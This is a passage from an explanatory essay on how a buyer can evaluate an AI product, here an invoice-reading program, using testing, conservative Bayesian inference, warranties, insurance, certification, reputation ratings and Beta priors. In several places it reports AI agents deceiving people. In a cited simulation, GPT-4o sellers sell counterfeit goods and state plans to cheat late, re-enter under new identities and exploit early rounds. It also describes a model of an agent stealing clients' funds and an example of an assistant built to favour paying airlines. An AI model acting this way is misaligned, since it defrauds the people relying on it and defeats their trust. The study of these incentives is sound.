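Being able to run the system at will is sufficient only if the evaluator can run it often enough. A few hundred runs would show the buyer the program's overall accuracy, but not whether the rare decimal-point error stays within its limit. A seller that runs the program on its own computers could also change it between the test and the sale. Shen concedes that understanding a system can reduce the data needed and can help when the contract is vague. Both matter most to an evaluator with little data.

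*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the opposite tradition, which developed for aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems. It requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, what could go wrong, how the designers have dealt with each danger, and how anyone can be sure they succeeded. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because testing can be used for frequent errors and understanding for those that must almost never occur.

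### What a careful development process predicts

For a commercial aircraft, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of that type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights, which implies a critical failure rate of no more than about one per billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the evaluator knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will survive another *n* hours is only about one in two. Supporting the required rate by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, which is more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

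Developers of such systems also rely on how they build them. They identify the hazards, change the design to remove or reduce each one, and write requirements that should keep the system safe in its expected surroundings. Getting the assumptions about those surroundings right is often the hardest part. The developers then show that the detailed specification meets the requirements, that the finished program matches the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm. They set out the claims, evidence and reasoning in a document called an *assurance case*.

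This process gives a degree of confidence that the system contains no critical faults, and so will have no critical failures, rather than directly predicting a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby show how much this confidence can reduce the testing needed. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs the evaluator can defend. If the evaluator is 95% confident that the process has worked, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. For a first year of service involving 100,000 hours, developers therefore need to test for only 10,000, which ten copies of the system could complete in six weeks.

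The weak point is the 95% figure, which Bloomfield and Rushby use as an illustration and do not derive from the results of past projects. If it is right, then even before anyone has tested the system, it has at least a 95% chance of never failing critically, so most of the assurance comes from this figure.

The safety record of commercial aircraft has been cited as a justification for the traditional methods. The record is good evidence that aviation as a whole works, but it also reflects trained pilots, backup equipment and maintenance. Because airliners have to be certified, there is also no comparable fleet built without such methods. The target failure rate is also too low to confirm from flight experience. A billion 90-minute flights come to 1.5 billion hours, and by the rule of three, even no failures in that time would only support an upper bound of two failures per billion hours.

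An evaluator could instead count how many systems built by the same process later turned out to have a critical fault. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 20 have such a fault, the evaluator would need 59 systems in a row without one. Few designers have built that many comparable systems, and some faults stay hidden for years. A rigorous process is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but this evidence gives little basis for estimating how many fewer.

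The case is weaker still for a system that learned its task. Training adjusts millions or even billions of numbers inside a neural network by trial and error, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand the result almost completely. They say systems with such components may not qualify for the tenfold reduction in testing. They recommend putting as little trust as possible in the learned part and surrounding it with simpler *guards*, some of them conventional programs that engineers can verify thoroughly. This is difficult for a self-driving car, because a guard usually needs machine learning to detect other vehicles.

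The invoice buyer has an easier problem. A few lines of conventional code could compare the invoice total with the buyer's purchase order and hold any payment more than 10% above the order for a clerk. If the buyer had placed an order and recorded the price correctly, this would catch an amount a hundred times too large, however the program came to misread it. Checking that the items on the invoice add up to the total would be less reliable, because both figures would depend on the program's own reading of the digits.

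## Whether the guarantor's word can be relied on

Checking payments against purchase orders limits the cost of a misread invoice, but the buyer still depends on the seller for most of what it knows about the program. The seller ran the 500 tests, counted the errors and described the method. The buyer can treat the seller as a court treats a witness, by asking whether the seller is in a position to know, whether it has a reason to mislead, and what it would lose if its claim proved false (its *stake* as guarantor).

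### Competence and interests

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who trusts an AI assistant is also trusting its developer. The assistant has to be capable of its task and aligned with the user's values and interests, which requires a developer with the skill and the motivation to build it that way.

A developer can lack skill or good motives without lacking both. A well-meaning developer might train a medical assistant on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their health, and the assistant would give persuasive but unsafe advice. In another example, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit their tastes, but the developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. That assistant works as its developer intended, so testing whether it can book a flight would not reveal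 the bias.

The invoice buyer can look for such a conflict in the contract. A seller that charges for every invoice entered without a clerk's help has a reason to let the program guess. Charging only for correct entries would remove that incentive.

A guarantor can also be honest but poorly informed. Manzini and colleagues point out that one company may develop a model and another turn it into a product. The second company can offer only hearsay about how the first trained the model.

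Users usually know much less than developers about what a system optimises for and which safety checks it has been through. Where interests may conflict and outsiders can't judge the motives, Manzini and colleagues suggest relying on assurances that reduce the need for trust. They want evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and the outside bodies that oversee it, though they say this documentation signals trustworthiness without proving it. All six worked for Google, which develops assistants itself, but their argument gives users reasons to look beyond what developers tell them.

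### What a claim is worth as evidence

A claim is evidence that a system is good only to the extent that guarantors of bad systems would not make it. In terms of odds,

odds after the claim = odds before × (share of good systems with the claim ÷ share of bad systems with the claim).

Suppose the buyer thinks the invoice reader is as likely to be good as bad. Suppose also that every seller of a good program says it is accurate, and so do 60% of the sellers of bad ones. Out of 100 good programs and 100 bad ones, 160 would come with the claim, and 100 of those would be good. The claim therefore raises the probability that the program is good from 50% to 62.5%. If every seller of a good program also offered a warranty, and only 10% of the sellers of bad ones did, a warranty would raise the probability to 91%.

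| Share of bad systems with the claim | Chance the system is good, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 62.5% | 29% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 10% | 91% | 71% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% |

These shares are invented, and a real buyer will rarely have figures for them. But the buyer can still ask what the seller of a bad program would have to do to make the same claim. Almost every seller will say that a product "automates invoice entry", because saying so commits them to nothing. Signing a claim about handwritten invoices, with a number and a penalty for missing it, is riskier for a seller whose program reads handwriting badly than for one whose program reads it well.

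A seller's refusal to offer a warranty is also evidence. If only 70% of sellers of good programs offer warranties because the rest are too small, a warranty raises the probability that a program is good from 50% to 87.5%, and a refusal lowers it to 25%. A refusal is weaker evidence if the buyer knows that the seller has a policy of refusing all such requests.

### What a warranty reveals

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Sanford Grossman explained how a warranty can reveal what a seller knows. The seller of the most reliable product can promise full compensation cheaply, because it will seldom have to pay. Buyers then expect less of products without a warranty. The seller of the next most reliable product loses by being grouped with them, so it offers a warranty too. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn until only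 the worst has nothing to gain, and buyers can take a missing warranty as a sign of the worst quality. Grossman applied the same argument to disclosure. If buyers can later prove a statement false and have the seller punished, a seller's silence leads them to assume the worst.

Suppose the invoice seller earns 100 from a contract and must pay 1,000 if the program fails to meet the claim. With a probability of failure *p*, its expected gain is

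100 − 1,000*p*,

which is positive only if *p* is below 10%. This assumes that the buyer won't sign without the warranty. If the seller could earn 40 from a contract that had none, the warranty would bring in only 60 more, and the seller would offer it only if it put failure below 6%.

The *p* in this formula is the seller's own estimate. A seller that believes its program will fail 5% of the time will offer the warranty even if the true figure is 50%. A warranty therefore shows that the seller is confident, which is useful only if the seller has good grounds for its confidence.

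The stake also depends on what the seller would actually pay. If the seller has only 300, its limit on *p* rises from 10% to 33%. If the buyer could notice and prove only half of all failures, the limit would be 20%. If the contract caps compensation at the 100 that the seller earns, the seller can expect to gain unless failure is certain, so its offer is almost no evidence about the program.

A buyer who will be compensated for every loss has less reason to scan invoices carefully or check large payments, so sellers protect themselves with conditions and exclusions. If these remove the cases in which the program is most likely to fail, even the seller of a bad program can afford to offer the remaining guarantee.

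Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested a form of warranty in a simulated market where the language model GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. An honest sale of a high-quality product earned the seller 4, while selling a low-quality product as high-quality earned 6. Buyers learned the quality after paying and could then rate the seller. In one version, sellers could back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false.

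A seller who backed a lie with a deposit and was caught lost 2 on the sale. If buyers challenge a share *c* of such lies, a lie earns 6 − 8*c* on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest sale once *c* is above 25%. Lying can therefore earn less than honest selling even when most lies go unchallenged.

Counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 per run with ratings alone to 14.0 with deposits available, although the total number of sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers and buyers both did better on average. These results come from five runs with one model and depended on details of the market. When Lei and colleagues let sellers talk to one another and put them under financial pressure, counterfeit sales were below 10 per run even with ratings alone. When the pressure was a price war, deposits made little difference (8.0 against 9.8).

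The simulated buyers always learned whether a seller had lied to them. The invoice buyer may not, because a wrong amount that no clerk notices never leads to a warranty claim. The invoice buyer could therefore agree with the seller that two clerks will check a random sample of 100 entries each month and that the results will decide whether the seller pays.

### Insurance without a loss history

A warranty is worth little if the seller can't pay, and an insurer can remove that risk by backing the promise. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover called aiSure, which developers can use to back their guarantees to customers about how an AI will perform. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such policies generally depend on a performance standard agreed in advance.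 For example, one might pay if a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly fell to 85%. A loss that the agreed measure doesn't capture may not be covered.

A motor insurer sets its prices from millions of past claims. An insurer covering a new AI system can instead examine how the developer built and tested it, run further tests, and estimate how likely the system is to miss the standard. Suppose an insurer will pay 1,000 if the invoice reader gets fewer than 70% of a month's 250 invoices right. The buyer's reweighted estimate of the invoice reader's accuracy is 74%. If that were exactly right, chance alone would put it below 70% in about 7% of months, so the cover would cost about 70 before the insurer's expenses and profit.

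But the 74% could easily be three points too high. Allowing for this raises the chance of a payment to about 15% and the price to about 150. More than half of the price is therefore due to the lack of evidence, and the seller could lower it by testing more handwritten invoices, if the results confirmed the earlier score. If the insurer wanted 400 for the same cover, the buyer could infer that it had probably found something the seller's figures don't show.

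Insurance against rare faults is harder to price, because a short test can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, yet cover for the second should cost a tenth as much. Software losses can also happen all at once. Car accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer with many drivers can predict its yearly total fairly well. But a faulty update that misreads decimal points for one customer may do so for every customer on the same day, so selling more policies on that program increases the insurer's exposure without spreading the risk.

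Insurance also makes the seller's guarantee weaker evidence that its claim is true. If the claim proves false, a fully insured seller's only loss is a higher premium later. The buyer is then relying on the insurer's judgment of the program. That judgment may well be better than the buyer's, but the buyer should ask whether the insurer tested the program or only read the seller's documents. Requiring the seller to bear the first part of any loss would keep some of its money at stake.

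### References chosen by the seller

Past customers have less reason than a seller to exaggerate, but they may not bother to share what they know. *Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) addresses this problem for software agents that have to choose partners among strangers. Each agent collects references from those it has worked with and presents them to potential partners, who then don't have to search for witnesses or persuade them to talk. In the paper's tests, agents that used such references found better partners sooner than agents that didn't.

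The invoice reader has no customers yet, so any references would come from customers of the seller's earlier products, and the seller would choose which ones. Suppose an earlier product had 20 customers, of whom 18 were satisfied if it was good and only 6 if it was bad. The seller can supply three satisfied customers in either case, so three good references don't change the odds that the product was good.

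The result is very different if the buyer gets the full list and draws three names at random. All three would be satisfied 72% of the time if the product was good and less than 2% of the time if it was bad. Three good references would then multiply the odds that the product is good by about 40. The buyer makes the same number of calls, so the difference comes only from who chose the names.

### Ratings in open markets for AI agents

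Where anyone can join a market and rate anyone else, even references that seem to come from strangers may come from the seller. A recent example is ERC-8004, a standard for public registries where AI agents can record an identity and receive feedback. The registries are kept on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all 173,473 agents registered on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains between the launch in early 2026 and 13 May.

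Most of the registrations were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. The number of registered identities had passed 550,000 by October 2026, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), but such a total is weak evidence of how many agents do any work.

The feedback was no better as evidence. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. The scores also had no common scale, because some reviewers rated from 0 to 5, others rated from 0 to 100, and some used the score field to record revenue in dollars.

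Misleading anyone who averages these scores can cost very little. An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90, and one top rating was enough to raise the median agent to 90 on every blockchain. Submitting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. Because the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating can also ruin a good average. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent that attack, but a large number of fake ratings could still distort the score.

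The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate from there. To find such accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced the source of each reviewer's first funds and flagged reviewers who shared one. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without those reviewers' feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on the respective chains would have had none left. A shared source is only indirect evidence of collusion, because unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same exchange. But however many reviewers colluded, if a good rating costs less than a cent, the owner of a bad agent can easily get one, so the rating hardly changes the odds that an agent is good.

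### What a new identity costs

Ratings influence a seller's behaviour only if it expects to stay in business long enough for bad ones to hurt it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles clients' money. In each period the agent can either earn an honest fee or take a large part of the money, lose its reputation and start again in a weaker position. The easier and quicker it is to rebuild its reputation, the less the agent loses by cheating.

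A good reputation can make cheating more tempting because it attracts more money to steal. Suppose the agent earns 6% of the money it handles in each period and could steal 70%. If it values each period's income 5% less than the previous period's, its future fees are worth 0.06 ÷ 0.05, or 1.2 times the money it handles. That is more than the 0.7 times it could steal, so a better reputation gives it more reason to stay honest. If it values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's, the fees are worth only 0.6 times the money, and a better reputation makes theft more attractive. This comparison applies when reputation changes very slowly. Gatta and colleagues chose the 6% and 70% for their calculations without data from any market.

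Deposits help in this model too, but they make honest business less profitable, because the money an honest agent has to lock away could have earned something elsewhere. A larger deposit therefore never leads an honest agent to put more effort into quality, and may lead it to put in less.

The sellers simulated by Lei and colleagues appeared to see the same opportunities without any prompting. When the researchers asked about their plans in the market with ratings alone, all the sellers said they intended to cheat near the end, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them. About 63% intended to return under a new identity, and 43% intended to exploit the opening rounds, before any ratings appeared. These answers overstate how much cheating took place, since most sales were honest. But human sellers have shown some of the same behaviour. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative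 feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

Someone evaluating a new system has no ratings from earlier buyers to consult. The seller's other business can make up for this if the seller would lose that business by cheating. A company that sells accounting software to 2,000 firms under its own name has far more to lose from one dishonest product than a company formed last month to sell only that product. If the new company has a wealthy parent, the buyer can ask the parent to sign the warranty.

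Zhang and colleagues propose to limit losses without first working out which sellers are honest. Each participant in their system sets a limit on how much it will trust another, and a payment can go through only along a chain of participants whose limits are high enough. If the limits honest participants have set for a group of cheats add up to 20, they can have no more than 20 at risk with that group at any one time, whether the group has five identities or 10,000. The limit works only if honest participants are careful about whom they trust.

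### Certificates and proofs

Independent certification replaces the seller's word with that of someone who has examined the system and doesn't profit from selling it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue for it on economic grounds in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). When buyers can't distinguish a careful developer from one that uses the same marketing language, they discount both, and the careful one can't recover what it spent on safety. Publishing more information doesn't solve this, because a developer that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors, regulators and anyone who might sue, while one that stays silent avoids that risk. This goes against Grossman's argument, which requires buyers to treat silence as bad news.

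The paper, published by the Digital Trust Council to make the case for certification, compares ten existing standards, laws and tools, none of which requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Several, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, deal mainly with how an organisation manages its work. A company that sells invoice-reading software could meet such a standard even if its program reads only 60% of handwritten amounts. The buyer therefore has to check what the certificate covers, including the version, the task and the test data.

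Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customer data, as evidence that certification can spread without a law. SOC 2 became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it from suppliers. This shows that buyers can create demand for certificates, but not whether certified suppliers handle data better.

The guarantor can prove some facts without a certifier. The ERC-8004 standard provides for three such checks in another registry, which had not been launched on the three blockchains when Xiong and colleagues collected their data. A mathematical proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output. Secure hardware can confirm which software it is running. Other parties can repeat the computation and lose a deposit if they report it falsely. Any of these could help reassure the invoice buyer that the seller hasn't swapped the program since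 the test, but a program can run as specified and still misread the amount.

Certification is less reliable when the seller chooses and pays the certifier, because strict certifiers then lose customers to lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had this conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they issued.

The damage can be large even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each one passes all good programs and, by mistake, 20% of bad ones. If a program is equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, a certificate raises the probability that it is good to 83%. But if the seller can try up to five certifiers, whose mistakes are independent, and show the buyer only a pass, a bad program will get at least one pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The certificate then raises the probability only to 60%, slightly lower than the probability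 after the seller's unsupported claim in the first example.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry can capture certifiers. They call for public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. Publishing every failed attempt would prevent a seller from trying five certifiers and hiding the failures. Buyers could also choose and pay the certifier themselves, although each would be tempted to wait for another to pay.

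The invoice buyer can measure accuracy on its own invoices without a certifier. An outside examiner would be more useful for checking what the buyer can't, such as whether the suppliers in the seller's test also appeared in the training data. The seller might show its records to an examiner bound to secrecy even if it would refuse to show them to a customer.

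## Combining the evidence into a prior

The buyer now has an estimate of 74% from reweighting the seller's results, along with the results of comparable programs and some idea of how far to believe the seller. Suppose the program then reads 32 of the buyer's first 50 local invoices correctly, which is 64%. Whether the buyer should then expect 64%, 74% or something in between depends on how many local results the earlier evidence is worth.

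### Counting imagined results

When each case ends in success or failure, evaluators often express a prior as a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β). It gives each possible success rate *x* a probability density proportional to

*x*^(α − 1) × (1 − *x*)^(β − 1).

α and β are easiest to think of as counts of imagined successes and failures. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β), the fraction that are successes. To update the distribution, the evaluator adds the real successes to α and the real failures to β.

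*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed this method for rating people who trade online. Every trader starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely. After seven good results and one bad one, the trader has Beta(8, 2) and an expected success rate of 80%, a little below the observed 87.5%.

Later reputation systems let the starting expectation vary. The version in Taylor, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Trust with Partial and Subjective Observability*, is

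expected success rate = (*p* + 2*a*) / (*p* + *n* + 2),

where *p* is the number of good results, *n* the number of bad ones and *a* the expectation before any results. With *a* = 0.5, it gives the same 80% for the trader above. Taylor and colleagues use 0.5 when nothing is known about a stranger, and otherwise predict *a* from the stranger's visible traits, much as Burnett and colleagues did with stereotypes.

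The 2 in this formula means that the starting expectation always counts as two observations, however good the evidence for it. An agent that has dealt with three similar partners gives its expectation the same weight as one that has dealt with 3,000. After ten real results, the expectation contributes only a sixth of the estimate. That may be enough for choosing between strangers in a busy market, but an evaluator with 500 test results would lose most of the information in them.

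Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give a more general formula, in which an adjustable number *W* replaces the 2:

expected success rate = (*p* + *aW*) / (*p* + *n* + *W*).

*W* is the *prior weight*, the number of local observations that the prior counts for. Herd and colleagues note that people usually set it to 2, one for each possible outcome, and that a higher value means uncertainty takes more evidence to reduce. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) describes the same constant as a soft threshold on the evidence needed to form an opinion. The paper also excludes complete certainty, which would correspond to infinite evidence. A buyer who started with an infinite *W* would never revise the prior, however many wrong amounts they saw.

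### Why the weight matters as much as the mean

Suppose the buyer counts its 74% as 20 observations. The prior is then Beta(14.8, 5.2), because 74% of 20 is 14.8. After 32 correct readings in 50, the estimate is

(14.8 + 32) / (20 + 50) = 66.9%.

If the buyer instead gave the 74% the weight of all 500 of the seller's test invoices, the estimate would still be 73.1%. With a weight of 2, it would be 64.4%. All three calculations use the same prior mean and the same local results.

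The weight also affects how certain the buyer appears to be. After the local test, the 95% range runs from about 56% to 77% with a weight of 20, and from about 69% to 77% with a weight of 500. Nearly all the precision of the narrower range comes from other people's invoices.

If the buyer will keep the program only if its expected accuracy is at least 70%, the decision depends on the weight given to the seller's evidence. The estimate reaches 70% at a weight of 75, so the buyer only needs to judge whether that evidence is worth more or less than 75 of its own invoices.

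### Setting the weight

One way to set the weight is to ask how far the true accuracy could plausibly be from the prior mean. A Beta distribution with mean *m* and weight *W* has a variance of *m*(1 − *m*)/(*W* + 1). If *s* is the standard deviation that the evaluator considers right, then

*W* = *m*(1 − *m*)/*s*² − 1.

For the buyer, *s* has two parts. One is sampling error in the seller's test, which contributes about 3 percentage points. The other comes from the possibility that the program reads handwriting from the buyer's suppliers better or worse than handwriting from the seller's. Since 60% of the buyer's invoices are handwritten, a 10-point difference in accuracy on handwriting changes overall accuracy by 6 points. The evaluator adds the squares of the two parts to get *s*². The table assumes that accuracy on printed invoices carries over unchanged.

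| Standard deviation of the difference on handwriting | Prior weight | Estimate after 32 correct in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 217 | 72.1% |
| 5 points | 107 | 70.8% |
| 10 points | 42 | 68.6% |
| 15 points | 20 | 66.9% |

A weight of 500 is therefore too high even if the seller's suppliers write exactly like the buyer's, because so few of the seller's test invoices were handwritten. The weight of 20 is reasonable if a difference of 15 points on handwriting wouldn't be surprising. The break-even weight of 75 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 points.

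The buyer still has to choose a figure for that difference. If the seller's test invoices came from several companies, the variation in the program's accuracy on handwriting from one company to the next would be direct evidence. Results from other products are weaker evidence, because they mix differences between programs with differences between settings.

The buyer should choose the weight before running the local test, since choosing it afterwards would let them get any estimate between 64% and 74%. They should also check that the results are compatible with the prior. A program with an accuracy of exactly 74% would read 32 or fewer of 50 invoices correctly about 8% of the time, so a result of 32 is low but still compatible with the prior. If the program had read only 20 correctly, a prior weight of 20 would give an estimate of about 50%, which neither the seller's test nor the local one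 supports. In that case, something important probably differs between the two settings, and the buyer should set the seller's results aside and find out what it is.

### When several sources repeat one test

Suppose the buyer finds the seller's accuracy figures in a brochure, a trade magazine and a certifier's report. If the magazine and the certifier copied their figures from the seller, all three sources report the same test, and the prior weight should stay at 20 observations. Counting each source as 20 observations would raise the weight to 60 and the estimate after the local test from 66.9% to 69.5%. With ten such sources, the estimate would be 72%.

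Jøsang and Ismail let evaluators combine reports by adding their counts, as long as each report is counted only once. Herd and colleagues similarly add the evidence from independent sources, meaning sources that draw on distinct bodies of information, and average the evidence from dependent ones. Averaging three copies of the seller's result leaves the weight at 20.

The overlap is often only partial. If the certifier ran the program on the seller's 500 invoices and 100 of its own, only the 100 are new. Other overlaps are harder to notice. The seller may be willing to offer a warranty because it is confident in the same 500 results, and an insurer may have set its price after reading them. The warranty and the price can make those results more believable, but they don't increase the number of invoices tested.

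The buyer can also count its own data twice. If it used 50 local handwritten invoices to decide that the seller's 60% was too high, and lowered the prior, it shouldn't count the same 50 invoices again as new results.

Jøsang and Ismail have a separate rule for reports from sources that may be unreliable, which reduces the count according to the source's own record. A source with *g* good past results and *b* bad ones can contribute at most 2*g*/(*b* + 2) observations. If a source with 8 good results and 2 bad ones reports 500 test results, they count as about 4 observations. A report from a source with no record adds no observations. This protects traders from strangers who praise their friends, but it would leave the first buyer of a new company's product with no prior evidence. That buyer can depend less on the seller's honesty by asking for the individual test results and checking a sample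 of them.

### Rare failures and the shape of the prior

The same method works badly for the decimal-point error, which the buyer can tolerate on no more than 1 invoice in 1,000. When the buyer is estimating typical accuracy, 50 or 100 local results soon correct a poorly shaped prior. But if a failure is rare, the local results may all be successes, and the conclusion then depends heavily on how the prior spreads its probability over very small failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that an evaluator who has to draw a complete curve for the prior will add assumptions that no evidence supports, which can make the result dangerously optimistic.

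*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by using the least favourable prior that fits the few beliefs the evaluator can defend. Bloomfield and Rushby used it to relate development methods to testing.

In the simplest case, the evaluator can defend one statement: they have confidence *T* that the failure rate is at most *e*. They want to know how confident they can be that the rate is at most *r*, a looser limit than *e*, after *n* independent trials without a failure. The least favourable prior puts all its probability at two points.

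The first point carries probability *T*. It could be anywhere from 0 to *e*, and the worst place is *e*, because a lower failure rate would make the clean run more likely, and so stronger evidence for the system. The second point carries the remaining 1 − *T*. If it were at or below *r*, the system would satisfy the claim. If it were far above *r*, the clean run would make that failure rate very unlikely. The worst place is therefore just above *r*, where the system fails the claim but is hardest to detect.

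The chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *e*)^*n* at the first point and almost exactly (1 − *r*)^*n* at the second. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence that the rate is at most *r* is at least

*T*(1 − *e*)^*n* / [*T*(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *r*)^*n*].

For the invoice reader, *r* is 1 in 1,000. Suppose the buyer's statement is about a rate ten times lower, so *e* is 1 in 10,000.

| *T* | No trials | 1,000 clean | 3,000 clean | Clean trials needed for 95% |
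|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 21% | 62% | 5,710 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% | 94% | 3,270 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 830 |

Before any trials, the formula returns *T*, the value the evaluator put in. A buyer who enters 90% confidence in the program gets 90% back and has learned nothing from the calculation. After 1,000 clean invoices, the buyer's doubt has fallen from 10% to 4.3%.

At 250 invoices a month, 830 clean trials would take just over three months, compared with a year for the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. However, only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the rate is within the limit, given the run and the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues compare the two results because decision-makers often treat "95% confidence" of either kind as sufficient.

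They apply the method to self-driving cars, for which the RAND study required 275 million miles without a death. An evaluator who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An evaluator who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can require more testing than the standard calculation.

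No amount of testing can support a limit below *e* with this prior. The evaluator has not said how far below *e* the rate might be, so a prior that gives no probability to rates below *e* fits the stated belief. If the buyer wants to claim a rate of 1 in 100,000, it has to defend some belief about rates that low before testing starts.

### After a failure

A single failure, such as one wrong amount, can weaken this argument far more than it weakens a Beta estimate. If the evaluator hasn't ruled out a perfect system, the least favourable prior may now put the probability *T* at a failure rate of zero. A perfect system could not have failed, so the failure rules it out and leaves only systems that violate the claim. The guaranteed confidence then falls to zero, and later successes cannot restore it.

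Salako and Muhammad (2025) defend this result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They argue that the method can be only as conservative as the evaluator's limited beliefs and observations allow, so a zero means the evidence is too weak to rule out the unfavourable conclusion. To avoid a zero, the evaluator has to justify a more detailed belief in advance, including some confidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

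Zhao and colleagues avoid the zero by assuming that every car has at least one fatal event per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. Their conservative method still requires 3.88 billion miles to support a limit of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, even with 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. An evaluator with a uniform prior would need 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because, in its worst case, a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

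The buyer should therefore decide before testing how it will respond to a failure. It could go back to the ordinary limit and the longer test that a failure requires, or state its prior beliefs in more detail. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, if the seller fixes the fault, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the past successes in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero.

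### Conservative about what?

A prior that is the worst case for one question may be favourable for another. Suppose the buyer wants to know the expected rate of decimal-point errors so it can set aside money for them. It starts with *T* = 0.9 and *e* = 1 in 10,000, as before, and sees 100 clean invoices. The two-point prior from the formula above gives an expected rate of about 1 in 5,500. But a system can have a failure rate well above 1 in 1,000 and still often pass 100 trials. The worst prior for this question puts the remaining 0.1 of probability on a rate of about 1 in 100, which gives an expected rate of about 1 in 2,000. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst-case prior for the wrong question always makes the result too optimistic.

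The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 1,000 invoices came from 20 suppliers, with 50 nearly identical invoices each, they could provide about as much evidence as 20 independent trials, rather than 1,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic.

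In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao develop a version of the method in which the evaluator also states how likely successes and failures are to come in clusters. A long run without failures may then mean that the system is reliable, or that the tests keep repeating one easy outcome. In their example, an evaluator starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. As trials without failures accumulate, the evaluator's confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises at first but eventually falls, because the test cases may have been unrepresentatively easy or the people checking the results may have missed some failures.

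If the system might be perfect, a clean run can't reduce confidence in this way, but doubt about whether the results are clustered still limits how high confidence can go. With 70% confidence in perfection and a 10% chance that results are clustered, the guaranteed confidence can never exceed 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. In some of the cases studied, a system that has failed a few times earns more confidence than one that never has, because isolated failures are evidence against the theory that every test gives the same result. The buyer could reduce the doubt more cheaply by choosing invoices from many suppliers and including some amounts with known errors to see whether the clerks notice.

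### New versions and new settings

If a version of the invoice reader has processed thousands of invoices without a decimal-point error, the buyer would like some of that record to count for the next version. Several industries rely on arguments that a change makes things no worse. US regulators accept some medical devices as "substantially equivalent" to earlier ones, and European railways have a principle that a new system should be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. These principles do not determine how many of the old results should count.

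Zhao and colleagues extend the conservative method to this problem by adding a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. Provided that φ + *T* is greater than 1, the least favourable prior then has three possibilities:

| Possibility in the worst case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both versions only just meet the goal *e* | φ + *T* − 1 |
| Both versions have a rate of about *r*, just too high | 1 − *T* |
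| The old version is almost perfect and the new one has a rate of about *r* | 1 − φ |

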